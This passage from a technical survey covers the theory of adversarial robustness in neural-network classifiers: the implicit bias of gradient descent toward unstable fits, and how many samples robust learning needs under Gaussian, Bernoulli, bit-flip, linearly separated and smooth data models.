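In that case every example passes certification, yet a future input is unstable with probability $k/2^{n+1}$. With one moved corner in dimension 10, a sample of 1,000 misses it 61% of the time. Finding it with 95% probability takes about 6,100 examples in dimension 10, 6.3 million in dimension 20 and $8\times10^{30}$ in dimension 100. The number of samples needed for certification meant to exclude every failure can therefore grow exponentially with the dimension.

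But inputs this hard to find are equally unlikely to occur. Suppose 1,000 validation examples, drawn independently of the network, all pass. If more than 0.3% of future inputs were unstable, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%, whatever the input distribution or dimension. Finding no failures in $M$ examples therefore bounds the failure rate at about $3/M$ with 95% confidence, but no finite $M$ can show that the rate is zero. An application that can have at most one failure in a billion inputs would need about three billion certified examples.

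Assumptions about the data can replace some of those samples. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that existing certificates are often too conservative because they don't use structure. Their own certificate assumes that a pretrained network's internal representations approximately form clusters, so it is only as reliable as that assumption.

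### Which fit gradient descent prefers

The cube theorem does not determine which of the two fits training finds, which depends on the training algorithm. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and gradient flow is the idealised version with infinitely small steps. When many networks fit the data, these methods tend to find some rather than others, which is called implicit bias.

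Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, build on a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. Let $N_\theta$ be the score of a two-layer ReLU network (one hidden layer and an output) with weights and biases $\theta$, and let the labels $y_i$ be 1 or −1. Suppose that gradient flow on the logistic loss, or on the similar exponential loss, reaches a small enough loss to label every training example correctly. From then on, the direction of $\theta$ converges to a KKT point (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point) of the problem

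$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_iN_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution but may not be a solution. Roughly, gradient flow tends towards networks that use small weights to reach a score of 1 on every example. Researchers call this margin maximisation, where the margin is the score relative to the size of the weights, not the distance from an input to the decision boundary.

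A case from Vardi and colleagues shows how much networks that fit the same data can differ in stability. The data are $d$ examples, one along each coordinate axis at distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin, with half in each class. One network gives each example its own unit, with a bias that keeps the unit off for all other examples. A second network drops the biases and halves the incoming weights. It produces the same scores on the data, but every example is exactly at the threshold of all the other units, so a small perturbation can activate half of them together. The table adds a third network, with one unit per class that points towards the class average. The figures are for $d=1{,}000$, with each unit's incoming and outgoing weights balanced to minimize the sum of their squares.

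| Network | Hidden units | Sum of squared weights and biases | Margin at each example (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per example, with biases | 1,000 | 2,004 | 15.8 |
| One unit per example, no biases | 1,000 | 63 | 1.4 |
| One unit per class, no biases | 2 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

All three networks give a score of 1 or −1 on every example. The preference for small weights points towards the least stable one.

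The theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers $m$ nearly orthogonal training examples on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, with a fixed share in each class. If the examples are exactly orthogonal, $m$ can be up to about $d/3$. Some two-layer network withstands every ℓ2 perturbation up to a fixed fraction of $\sqrt d$. Yet at every KKT point, subtracting a single vector of size at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/m}$ from the examples in one class and adding it to those in the other flips the label of every training example. The vector is proportional to $\sum_i y_ix_i$, so it depends only on the data and works on every network that gradient flow can converge to, regardless of the network's width or initial weights.

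With random points on the sphere, the theorem allows only about $\sqrt d$ examples, and the size of the perturbation is then about $d^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. In 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, that size is 10, compared with a possible 100.

Vardi and colleagues also tested larger samples, with up to $d^{1.5}$ random points in up to 1,000 dimensions. In these runs, at least 92% of the examples had scores within 10% of the smallest score, and adding a single vector much shorter than $\sqrt d$ flipped the classification of all of those examples. The results were almost the same for widths from 100 to 8,000. Greater width allows an architecture to contain a stable network, but in these runs it did not lead gradient descent to one.

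### Clusters and unseen inputs

These results concern stability at the training examples. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended them to new inputs and to training sets much larger than the input dimension. Their data form $k$ Gaussian clusters, each with a single label, whose centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly at right angles to each other. With at least $k\ln^2 d$ training examples, every KKT point has low error on new inputs, however wide the network.

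If each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a single perturbation of size at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes the trained network's label for almost every new input. Another two-layer network of width $k$ labels almost all inputs correctly and withstands perturbations up to $\sqrt d/8$. When the clusters are tight, the nearest-neighbour rule does the same, up to a constant factor in the perturbation size. The instability therefore comes from which network training selects, not from the finite sample.

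The theorem allows few clusters relative to the number of input coordinates. With ten clusters and exactly perpendicular centres, it requires about 50 million coordinates if the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 1. If the clusters are much tighter, with standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, about 3,400 coordinates are enough, slightly more than in a CIFAR-10 image. The theorem also excludes noisy labels.

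Directions in which the data do not vary are another source of instability. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies two-layer networks with random initial weights, where gradient methods train only the first layer. Each update to a unit's weights is a combination of training inputs, so it lies in the same subspace as the data. The components of the weights perpendicular to that subspace keep their random initial values, so the network remains sensitive to input changes in those directions, which have nothing to do with the classes.

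### Averaged features

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, asked whether a different activation function could reverse the bias. They scaled the $K$ cluster centres to length 1, made them exactly perpendicular, and compared two classifiers. The first uses two units, each pointing towards the average of one class's cluster centres, as in the last row of the table. The second uses one unit per cluster.

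Both classifiers are accurate on unaltered inputs when the noise is small. The averaging classifier fails at a perturbation size just above $1/\sqrt K$, which is 0.32 for $K=10$. The classifier that separates the clusters withstands perturbations up to about $\sqrt2/2$, or 0.71. This is half the distance between two centres, so no classifier can do much better.

That is nearly a third of the length of a cluster centre, which is not a small change. The data would need 10,000 clusters for the limit to fall to 1% of the centre's length. The theory of averaging therefore explains why a network can be less stable than the best one, but when there are few clusters it does not explain failures under imperceptible changes.

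The separating classifier in this comparison uses a polynomial ReLU. For an input of length 1, each unit's output is the usual ReLU output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the input and the unit's weights. With $p=1$ this is the ordinary ReLU. With $p=3$ the unit responds weakly unless the input points in nearly the same direction as its weights.

This changes the early phase of training. If the initial weights are very small, each unit's weight vector first changes direction and only later grows. It turns towards a weighted sum of the examples that activate the unit. For $p=1$ all those examples count equally, and the vector ends up pointing near the class average. For $p=3$ each example counts in proportion to the squared cosine of its angle to the weight vector, so the nearest cluster dominates. Min and Vidal proved a version of this for a simplified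 training set of the exact cluster centres, but only conjectured that full training reaches the two classifiers. In simulations with 1,000 dimensions and 10 clusters, full training came close to both.

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved the part of the conjecture about ordinary ReLU networks, in a slightly different setting. They used gradient descent with finite steps and trained only the first layer, keeping the output weights fixed. After a finite number of steps, each unit's weights are close to a multiple of the average of its class's cluster centres. The network then has almost 100% standard accuracy but almost zero robust accuracy at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, where $d$ is the dimension, $k$ is the number of clusters and the centres have length $\sqrt d$. The proof needs $d$ to be at least of order $k^{10}$, which for ten clusters means ten billion times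 an unspecified constant. The averaging also appeared in their simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, well outside the range the proof covers.

Li and colleagues then changed the labels instead of the activation function. They trained a network to classify each input by cluster and afterwards grouped the clusters into the two classes. Gradient descent now aligned each unit with one cluster, and robust accuracy was almost 100% at a radius of order $\sqrt d$. The more detailed labels do not guarantee this outcome, because the same kind of network can also classify every cluster correctly with units that partly average the clusters in a class. Its robust accuracy is then almost zero at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. Both fits exist, as on the cube, but here there is a proof that gradient descent finds the stable one.

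Image experiments give some support to both remedies. Li and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks, a common deep architecture, to sort MNIST digits into odd and even and CIFAR-10 images into two groups of five classes. Networks trained on all ten labels had higher robust accuracy on the two-way task than networks trained only on the two group labels. Min and Vidal found that a larger $p$ improved robust accuracy on the odd–even task without reducing standard accuracy. The units in their networks did not learn individual digits, however, so the improvement must have a different or broader cause than the theory describes.

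A year later, Min and Vidal (2025) proved the other part of the conjecture, about the polynomial ReLU, in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*. They determined the largest ℓ2 perturbation that any accurate classifier can withstand on data from clusters with perpendicular centres. They then proved that gradient flow on a two-layer network with this activation function finds a classifier that reaches the limit, without adversarial training. On this kind of data, the choice of activation function can therefore determine whether training finds the stable or the unstable fit.

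### How long the preference takes to act

Gradient flow theorems often describe a limit that training approaches but never reaches. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, measured how slowly training approaches a stable limit. They trained a network with two ReLU units on two examples, at −1 and 1. The best decision boundary is at 0, with a margin of 1. Gradient descent converges to it from almost every starting point that already labels both examples correctly, but after $t$ steps the margin is still below 1 by an amount proportional to $1/\ln t$.

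The boundary lies at a ratio whose numerator settles at a constant set by the initial weights and whose denominator grows only as $\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. Of 10,000 runs with standard random initial weights, 2,368 learned to label both examples. In about 10% of such successful runs, the numerator is at least 1, so reducing the shortfall to 1% requires a denominator of at least 100 and, by the paper's update rules, more than $10^{40}$ steps.

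Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow. It is too slow for reaching the optimum, but the network is not unstable in the meantime. When the numerator is 1, the margin is already about 0.92 after a million steps of size 0.05. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to be at least as slow, since these can contain the same two-unit system, but the proof does not cover them.

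Slow convergence also makes the results about unstable limits less applicable to ordinary training. In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues kept raising the step size until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$, far lower than where engineers normally stop. The theorem of Li and colleagues does not have this problem because it applies after a finite number of steps. In their setting, the averaging comes from the early phase of training, so stopping sooner would not prevent it.

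## How many samples robustness needs in specific data models

Even with the right architecture and training algorithm, a network needs enough examples to learn where the classes lie. Depending on which of the data models below applies, achieving low robust error takes anywhere from the same number of examples as achieving low standard error to exponentially more. Throughout, $d$ is the number of input coordinates and $n$ is the number of examples.

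### Two Gaussian classes

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two overlapping classes with labels 1 and −1. An input with label $y$ equals $y\theta$ plus noise. The vector $\theta$ is unknown and has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates have typical size 1. The noise is Gaussian and independent across coordinates, with standard deviation $\sigma$ of order $d^{1/4}$.

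When $d=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\sigma=20$, a single coordinate barely helps tell the classes apart, because the noise is 20 times the signal, but a weighted sum of a million coordinates is reliable. One labeled example is enough to choose the weights. The weight vector is that example's input multiplied by its label, and the classifier labels each new input by the sign of its weighted sum. The standard classification error is then about 0.6%. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this error is at most 1%, with high probability, whenever $\sigma$ is below a fixed multiple of $d^{1/4}$.

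Now suppose an adversary can change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, a perturbation radius of $\varepsilon$ in the ℓ∞ norm. The best attack on a weighted sum moves each coordinate against the sign of its weight $w_j$, which lowers the score of a correctly labelled input by $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the change to each coordinate is tiny compared with the noise, but the one-example classifier still has a robust error of about 93%, because the adversary's changes all add up in the sum while the noise largely cancels.

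More examples give better weights. Average the $n$ inputs after multiplying each by its label, and the result is $\theta$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$ per coordinate. The length of this weight vector is about $\sqrt d\,\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}$, and $\sum_j|w_j|$ is at most $\sqrt d$ times that length. The weighted sum for a new input with label 1 has a mean of about $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ times the length. For large $d$, the robust error is therefore below 1% if

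$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}}\;\ge\;\varepsilon+\frac{2.33\,\sigma}{\sqrt d}$$

The left-hand side is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and $\theta$. About 1% of a Gaussian lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean.

With $d=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\sigma=20$, this takes 9 examples at $\varepsilon=0.1$, 26 at 0.2 and 100 at 0.4. When $n$ is much smaller than $\sigma^2$, the left-hand side is roughly $\sqrt n/\sigma$, so $n$ has to grow as $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. Doubling the radius then quadruples the number of examples. Growth is slower at small radii because the second term on the right does not depend on $\varepsilon$ and makes up much of the right-hand side.

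Schmidt and colleagues prove a version with explicit constants. If $\sigma\le d^{1/4}/32$, then $64\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough for low robust error for any $\varepsilon$ between $d^{-1/4}/4$ and $1/4$. For smaller $\varepsilon$, one example is enough for low robust error too.

### Why no learner can do much better

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learner can reduce the number of examples needed by the simple averaged classifier by more than a factor of order $\log d$.

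They draw $\theta$ at random from a standard Gaussian distribution. After seeing $n$ examples, the learner's best estimate of $\theta$ is the average from before, multiplied by $n/(n+\sigma^2)$. Its coordinates have a typical size of $\sqrt{n/(n+\sigma^2)}$, the same quantity as in the inequality above. If they are all at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the adversary can subtract the whole estimate from every new input with label 1 and add it to every new input with label −1. Given the training data, both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero. No classifier can tell them apart, so the expected robust error is at least one half.

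The attack removes only the part of $\theta$ that can be inferred from the examples, and the learner cannot use the rest. The adversary does not need to know $\theta$ itself.

The largest of $d$ Gaussian coordinates is about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ times the typical size, and this is where the logarithm comes from. The theorem gives an expected robust error of at least $(1-1/d)/2$ whenever

$$n\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{8\ln d}$$

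In the example with a million coordinates, the proof implies that two samples are too few at $\varepsilon=0.4$, since any learner trained on two samples has an expected robust error of at least 49%. A hundred samples are enough, but the bounds don't determine whether a number in between would be.

Unlike the limits on fixed architectures, this limit holds for any classifier and any amount of computing power. A single perturbation per class is enough to cause the errors, and it depends only on the training data, so it works against every learner trained on those data. But the bound is an average over all possible $\theta$. Schmidt and colleagues point out that a learner can do better with prior information about $\theta$ or with less noisy data.

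The factor $\sqrt d$ also has little effect in this model until $d$ is very large. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image ($d=3{,}072$) and $\sigma=4.8$, about the most noise that one-example learning tolerates in that dimension, the inequality for the averaged classifier requires six examples at $\varepsilon=0.25$. The lower bound does not rule out robust learning from one example. The model shows that the ratio of robust to standard sample complexity can grow without bound as $d$ increases, but it gives no estimate for images.

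Kumano (2026) extends the comparison to transformers that learn a task from examples in their prompt, with no change to their weights. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* proves that, under mild conditions, robust prediction needs more of these examples than standard prediction to come equally close to the lowest possible error.

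### Unlabelled examples can replace labelled ones

The extra examples in the Gaussian model do not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved this in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), using a procedure called self-training. The learner trains a classifier on the few labelled examples, then uses it to label the unlabelled inputs. It then averages those inputs as if the guessed labels were correct.

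Guessed labels could distort the average in two ways. Some are wrong, and the errors depend on the noise, because the first classifier is more likely to guess 1 when the noise points along its weights. Both effects are small in the example with a million coordinates. The first classifier is wrong 0.6% of the time, which shrinks the average from $\theta$ to about $0.987\,\theta$, a vector of length 987. The dependence on the noise adds a vector of length 0.7 in the direction of the first classifier's weights. The guessed labels are independent of the noise in every direction perpendicular to those weights, so the noise in those directions averages out as it would with true labels.

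At $\varepsilon=0.4$, one labelled example and slightly over 100 unlabelled ones can therefore replace 100 labelled ones. In general, if there are enough labelled examples for low standard error, adding on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled inputs gives low robust error.

Self-training reduces the number of labels needed but not the total number of inputs. Removing labels cannot help a learner, so the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues still applies to the labelled and unlabelled inputs combined. The argument for self-training also requires that the unlabelled inputs come from the same two classes and that the first classifier is already accurate. Carmon and colleagues also applied self-training to images.

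### Inputs that can be rounded

Schmidt and colleagues compared the Gaussian classes with their Bernoulli model, in which every coordinate of the inputs and of the unknown vector $\theta$ is 1 or −1. Each coordinate of an input with label $y$ matches $y\theta$ with probability $1/2+\tau$. With a million coordinates, $\tau=0.039$ is enough for one training example to give a standard classification error below 1%, although each coordinate matches only about 54% of the time.

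A linear classifier is as fragile here as in the Gaussian model. Even with $\theta$ itself as its weights, its average margin is only $2\tau$ per coordinate, and the adversary can reduce that by $\varepsilon$. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $3\tau$, or 0.12 in this example, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however many examples the learner sees. For smaller radii, with $\tau$ of order $d^{-1/4}$, a learner restricted to linear classifiers needs at least order $\varepsilon^2d/\log d$ examples to do appreciably better than guessing. This bound grows faster in $d$ than the Gaussian one, but it only covers radii up to order $d^{-1/4}$, and at the largest of these it is of order $\sqrt d/\log d$.

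Rounding removes the need for extra examples to achieve robustness. Each coordinate is replaced by 1 if it is positive or zero and by −1 if it is negative, and the one-example classifier is then applied. Since each original coordinate is 1 or −1, a change smaller than 1 cannot flip its sign, so rounding restores the original input exactly. Robust error therefore equals standard error for every $\varepsilon<1$, and one example is enough for both.

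A ReLU network can do this rounding with a ramp made from two units for each coordinate. Gaussian inputs vary continuously, so they have no fixed set of values to round to. The lower bound for the Gaussian model also covers nonlinear classifiers.

The two models need the same number of examples for standard accuracy, so a learner's standard error can't be used to predict how many examples robustness will take. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the Bernoulli model explains why MNIST is comparatively easy, since its pixels are mostly black or white. In their experiments, rounding reduced the number of examples needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

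### An adversary who flips bits

For inputs made of bits, the natural radius is the number of bits $\rho$ that the adversary may flip. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) studies monotone conjunctions, which are among the simplest rules on bits, with uniformly random inputs. A monotone conjunction labels an input 1 if the bits at certain positions are all 1.

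For any constant $\kappa<2$ and large enough $d$, every robust learner provably needs more than $2^{\kappa\rho}$ examples, where $\rho$ is the number of bits the adversary can flip. With $\kappa$ close to 2, each additional bit multiplies this bound by almost 4. Without an adversary, a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough.

The proof uses two disjoint lists of $2\rho$ positions each. For $\rho=10$, a random input has ones in all 20 positions of a given list with probability about one in a million. With 360,000 random examples, there is an even chance that no example has ones in all the positions of either list. Every label is then 0, and the learner cannot tell which list defines the true rule.

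The adversary can nevertheless reach inputs where the two rules disagree. At least half of all inputs have ones in 10 or more of the 20 positions on the first list. Changing the remaining zeros on that list to ones takes at most 10 flips and produces an input that the first rule labels 1 and the second almost always labels 0. Whatever the classifier outputs there, it is wrong under one of the two rules. Averaged over which rule is true, the expected robust error is at least 5/48, or about 10%.

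This result depends on a different definition of robustness. Gourdeau and colleagues require the classifier to match the true rule at every input within $\rho$ flips, even where the true label differs from that of the original input. If the output only had to match the original label, a classifier that always outputs 0 would have a robust error of about one in a million in the hard case, without needing any examples. Exponentially many examples are needed because the classifier must match the true rule in a region that random examples almost never reach.

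When $\rho$ is at most about $\log d$, the exponential becomes a polynomial in $d$. Gourdeau and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same kind for a much larger class, the $k$-decision lists, which are ordered lists of if–then rules that each test at most $k$ bits. For every fixed $k$, a polynomial number of examples is enough against an adversary who flips $\log d$ bits, provided that the probabilities of inputs differing in one bit are within a constant factor $\alpha$ of each other. This bound is too large to be practical. Its exponent of $d$ is, up to a constant, $k\,8^k(1+\alpha)^{2k^2}$, which is 32,768 for uniform inputs and $k=2$.

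Gourdeau (2023) shows in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* that the exponential dependence remains for conjunctions under the uniform distribution even if the learner can request the true labels of points close to its training examples.

### Linearly separated classes

In the Gaussian model the classes overlap, so even the best classifier makes some errors. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, assume instead that some linear classifier has zero robust error at radius $\varepsilon$. They find that robust learning still needs more samples than standard learning, but only when the radius is close to the largest that any linear classifier can withstand.

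The hard case consists of $d$ parallel line segments in $d$ dimensions. Each segment has label −1 at one end and label 1 at the other, with an empty gap in between. The gaps are just wide enough for one flat boundary to pass through them all at distance $\varepsilon$ from the data, so a boundary with zero robust error must go through the middle of every gap. With $n$ examples, each segment gets about $n/d$ of them, and the example closest to the gap is typically about $d/n$ of the segment's length from it. The learner can locate each gap only to that precision, so its expected robust error is of order $d/n$. For standard accuracy, the boundary can cross each gap anywhere, and a learner that maximises the ℓ2 margin has a standard error of order $1/n$.

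The robust learner needs about $d$ times as many examples. The result holds for every ℓp norm with $p>1$, including ℓ∞. But the proof covers only learners that return a linear classifier, so a learner that returns a nonlinear one might need fewer examples on the same data.

If the classes are farther apart than the radius requires, the bound no longer depends on the dimension. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm with an expected robust error of order $D^2/(\gamma^2n)$, where $D$ is the ℓ2 diameter of the data after every input is enlarged to a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, and $\gamma$ is the ℓ2 distance from these balls to the best boundary. The algorithm goes through the examples one at a time and finds the worst perturbation of each for the current weights. If the perturbed input is misclassified, the algorithm multiplies it by its label and adds the result to the weights.

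In the ℓ2 norm, the bound on the number of samples grows without limit as the radius $\varepsilon$ approaches the distance from the data to the best boundary. Suppose that distance is 1 and the data have diameter 10. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the enlarged data have diameter $D=11$ and margin $\gamma=0.5$, so $D^2/\gamma^2$ is 484. It rises to about 14,000 at $\varepsilon=0.9$ and about 1.4 million at $\varepsilon=0.99$. In the Gaussian model, by contrast, doubling the radius only quadruples the number of samples needed. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the bound can again depend on the dimension $d$ through $D$, because an ℓ∞ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ has an ℓ2 diameter of $2\varepsilon\sqrt d$.

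Robust learning needs extra samples on linearly separated data for a different reason than it does on Gaussian classes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues restate a 2020 result by Dan, Wei and Ravikumar that bounds how far a learner's error exceeds the lowest possible error for Gaussian classes and perturbations in any norm. The excess is at least of order $L_{\text{rob}}\,d/n$ for robust error and at most of order $L_{\text{std}}\,d/n$ for standard error, where $L_{\text{rob}}$ and $L_{\text{std}}$ are the lowest possible robust and standard errors. The gap between the two therefore reflects how much harder the robust task is even for someone who knows the distribution. On linearly separated data both lowest errors are zero, so the whole gap comes from having to place the boundary more precisely.

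### When more data raises the standard loss

In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) report that more training data can increase an adversarially trained classifier's loss on unaltered inputs, but not its robust error.

Their first model again has two Gaussian classes. The loss is the linear function $-y\langle w,x\rangle$, and each weight must lie between $-W$ and $W$. This makes adversarial training easy to solve by hand, because every coordinate separates from the others. Let $m$ be the average of one coordinate over the training set, after multiplying each input by its label. The best weight is $W$ if $m>\varepsilon$, $-W$ if $m<-\varepsilon$, and zero in between. If the class mean in that coordinate is $\mu>0$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected weight is

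$$W\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\mu-\varepsilon)\sqrt n}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(\mu+\varepsilon)\sqrt n}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The coordinate's contribution to the expected loss on unaltered inputs is $-\mu$ times this.

When $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\mu$, $m$ sometimes exceeds $\varepsilon$ by luck if there are few examples, and training then picks the weight that is right for unaltered inputs. With many examples, $m$ settles near $\mu$, below $\varepsilon$, and the weight is zero. For $\mu=W=1$, $\sigma=2$ and $\varepsilon=1.2$, the expected weight is 0.32 after one example, 0.41 after four, 0.16 after 100 and 0.02 after 400. The loss therefore falls at first and then rises towards zero. A zero weight is sensible here because the adversary can move each class mean past the other at this radius,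 and more data only make it clearer that the coordinate cannot be used.

Min and colleagues also state that in an intermediate regime, with $\varepsilon$ slightly below $\mu$, the loss falls, rises and falls again as $n$ grows, but the formula above does not produce this pattern. For any $\varepsilon<\mu$, its first term grows with $n$ and the term it subtracts shrinks, so the loss falls with every added example. The argument that more data can hurt in this model therefore depends on radii at or above the class mean.

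In the second model, error is the number of mislabeled points. The inputs are $2N$ points in the plane, one at height $\mu$ with label 1 and one at height $-\mu$ with label −1 for each of $N$ horizontal positions. The boundary is a step function, and a very small penalty keeps it at height zero unless the training data require another height. With no data, the boundary already classifies every point correctly. If $\varepsilon>2\mu$, a classifier can withstand perturbations of a training point at height $\mu$ only if its boundary there lies below $-\mu$, which mislabels the opposite point. Each new horizontal position in the training data therefore adds an error. As in the first model, no classifier can withstand perturbations this large at both points, so neither model shows that more data are harmful at a radius where a robust classifier exists.

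### Smooth class probabilities

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) assumes much less about the shape of the classes than the models so far, which fix it almost completely. Inputs have a density on the $d$-dimensional unit cube that is bounded above and away from zero, and an input $x$ has label 1 with probability $p(x)$. Two exponents describe the difficulty. The first, the smoothness $\beta$, limits how abruptly $p$ can change. For $\beta\le1$, moving the input by a distance $h$ changes $p$ by at most a constant multiple of $h^\beta$. The second, $\alpha$, limits how many inputs are ambiguous, since the share with $p(x)$ within $t$ of 1/2 is at most a constant multiple of $t^\alpha$.

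They measure how far a classifier's robust error exceeds the lowest possible standard error, for ℓ2 perturbations of size up to $\varepsilon$. When $\alpha\beta<1$ and $p$ is equally smooth in every direction, the smallest excess that any learner can guarantee over the whole family of distributions is, up to a constant factor,

$$n^{-\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{2\beta+d}}+\varepsilon^{\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{\beta+1}}$$

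Statisticians call this a minimax rate. The first term is the usual error from learning from $n$ examples without an adversary. The second does not depend on $n$ and remains even for a learner that knows the distribution. In this model, a larger radius therefore reduces the number of examples worth collecting, because the second term dominates beyond about $\varepsilon^{-(2\beta+d)/(\beta+1)}$ examples. For $d=\beta=1$, and ignoring constants, this threshold is 1,000 examples at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 32 at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

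The second term comes from narrow strips in which $p$ rises above 1/2 and falls below it again. Suppose a strip has width $h$, so that $p$ differs from 1/2 by about $h^\beta$ inside it. A classifier that keeps both labels in the strip is unstable at every input within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary between them, which adds about $\varepsilon$ to its loss. A classifier that uses a single label throughout the strip adds about $h^{\beta+1}$ through extra standard errors. These two amounts are equal when $h=\varepsilon^{1/(\beta+1)}$. The condition on ambiguous inputs allows about $h^{\alpha\beta-1}$ such strips, and multiplying this number by $\varepsilon$ gives the second term.

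If smoothness varies by direction, the first term depends on the harmonic mean of the smoothness values and the second on the smallest value. Zhang and colleagues also construct a classifier that reaches the best rate over a range of smoothness values without knowing them in advance. It fits local polynomials at many resolutions and picks the fit with the lowest robust error on held-out data.

The same strips force a choice between the two kinds of accuracy. The best standard rate requires a classifier to keep narrow strips that the best robust rate requires it to ignore. Zhang and colleagues prove that for $\beta\le1$ and $\alpha\beta<1$, no learner can guarantee both rates over the whole family when

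$$n^{-\frac{\beta+1}{2\beta+d}}\;\ll\;\varepsilon\;\ll\;1$$

At smaller radii the adversary has little effect, and one classifier can achieve both the best standard rate and the best robust rate. For $d=\beta=1$ and $\alpha=1/2$, the two goals conflict at radii from $n^{-2/3}$ up to constant size. At $\varepsilon=n^{-1/2}$, for example, the best possible robust excess is of order $n^{-3/8}$, but a learner that keeps the best standard rate can guarantee only $n^{-1/3}$.

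The conflict is mild in this example. The two excesses differ by a factor of $n^{1/24}$, which is 1.8 for a million examples if the constants are equal, and both still go to zero as $n$ grows. The conflict also depends on the classes touching. Because $p$ is continuous and inputs fill the whole cube, any boundary passes through a region that contains data, so this family excludes classes with an empty gap between them.

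### The scalings side by side

The table gives orders of magnitude for a fixed target error, omitting constants. "Standard" is the number of examples needed for low standard error, and "robust" is the number needed for low robust error.

| Data model | Norm | Radius | Standard | Robust | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian classes | ℓ∞ | $\varepsilon$ from $d^{-1/4}/4$ to $1/4$ | 1 | Between $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ and $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ | Noise of order $d^{1/4}$; lower bound averages over unknown class means |
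| Same, with unlabelled inputs | ℓ∞ | As above | 1 labelled | 1 labelled and $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled | Unlabelled inputs come from the same classes |
| Bernoulli, linear classifier | ℓ∞ | $\varepsilon<3\tau$ | 1 | At least $\varepsilon^2d/\log d$ | $\tau$ of order $d^{-1/4}$ |
| Bernoulli, with rounding | ℓ∞ | $\varepsilon<1$ | 1 | 1 | Every coordinate is exactly 1 or −1 |
| Monotone conjunctions | Bits flipped | $\rho$ | $d$ | More than $2^{\kappa\rho}$, any $\kappa<2$ | Uniform inputs, large $d$; classifier must match the true rule at altered inputs |
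| Linearly separated, no room to spare | ℓp, $p>1$ | Largest that a linear classifier withstands | Independent of $d$ | $d$ | Learner returns a linear classifier |
| Linearly separated, spare distance $\gamma$ | ℓp, $p>1$ | $\varepsilon$ | Independent of $d$ | At most $D^2/\gamma^2$ | $D$ and $\gamma$ measured in ℓ2 after enlarging the data |
| Smooth class probabilities | ℓ2 | $\varepsilon$ | Excess falls as $n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}$ | Same rate up to $\varepsilon^{-(2\beta+d)/(\beta+1)}$ examples, then no further gain | Equal smoothness in all directions, $\alpha\beta<1$, inputs fill the cube |

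## Sample requirements that hold for any data distribution

The sample counts for Gaussian classes and bit strings depend on the data distribution, which engineers rarely know. Learning theorists also study how many examples are enough for any distribution. In 2019, the best known bound for robust learning was exponentially larger than the bound for ordinary learning. Two proofs from 2026 reduced it to the same order as the ordinary bound, but the learner may have to return a classifier from outside the class it started with.

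### The learning problem

The framework is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, applied to a fixed class of classifiers, such as all networks of one architecture, and a perturbation set for each input, such as an ℓ∞ ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The class is robustly learnable if there is a learner for which, given any target error $\eta$ and failure probability $p$, some number of examples $n$ is enough for every distribution. Here, "enough" means that with probability at least $1-p$, the learner's robust error is at most $\eta$ above the lowest in the class. In the realisable case, that lowest error is zero.

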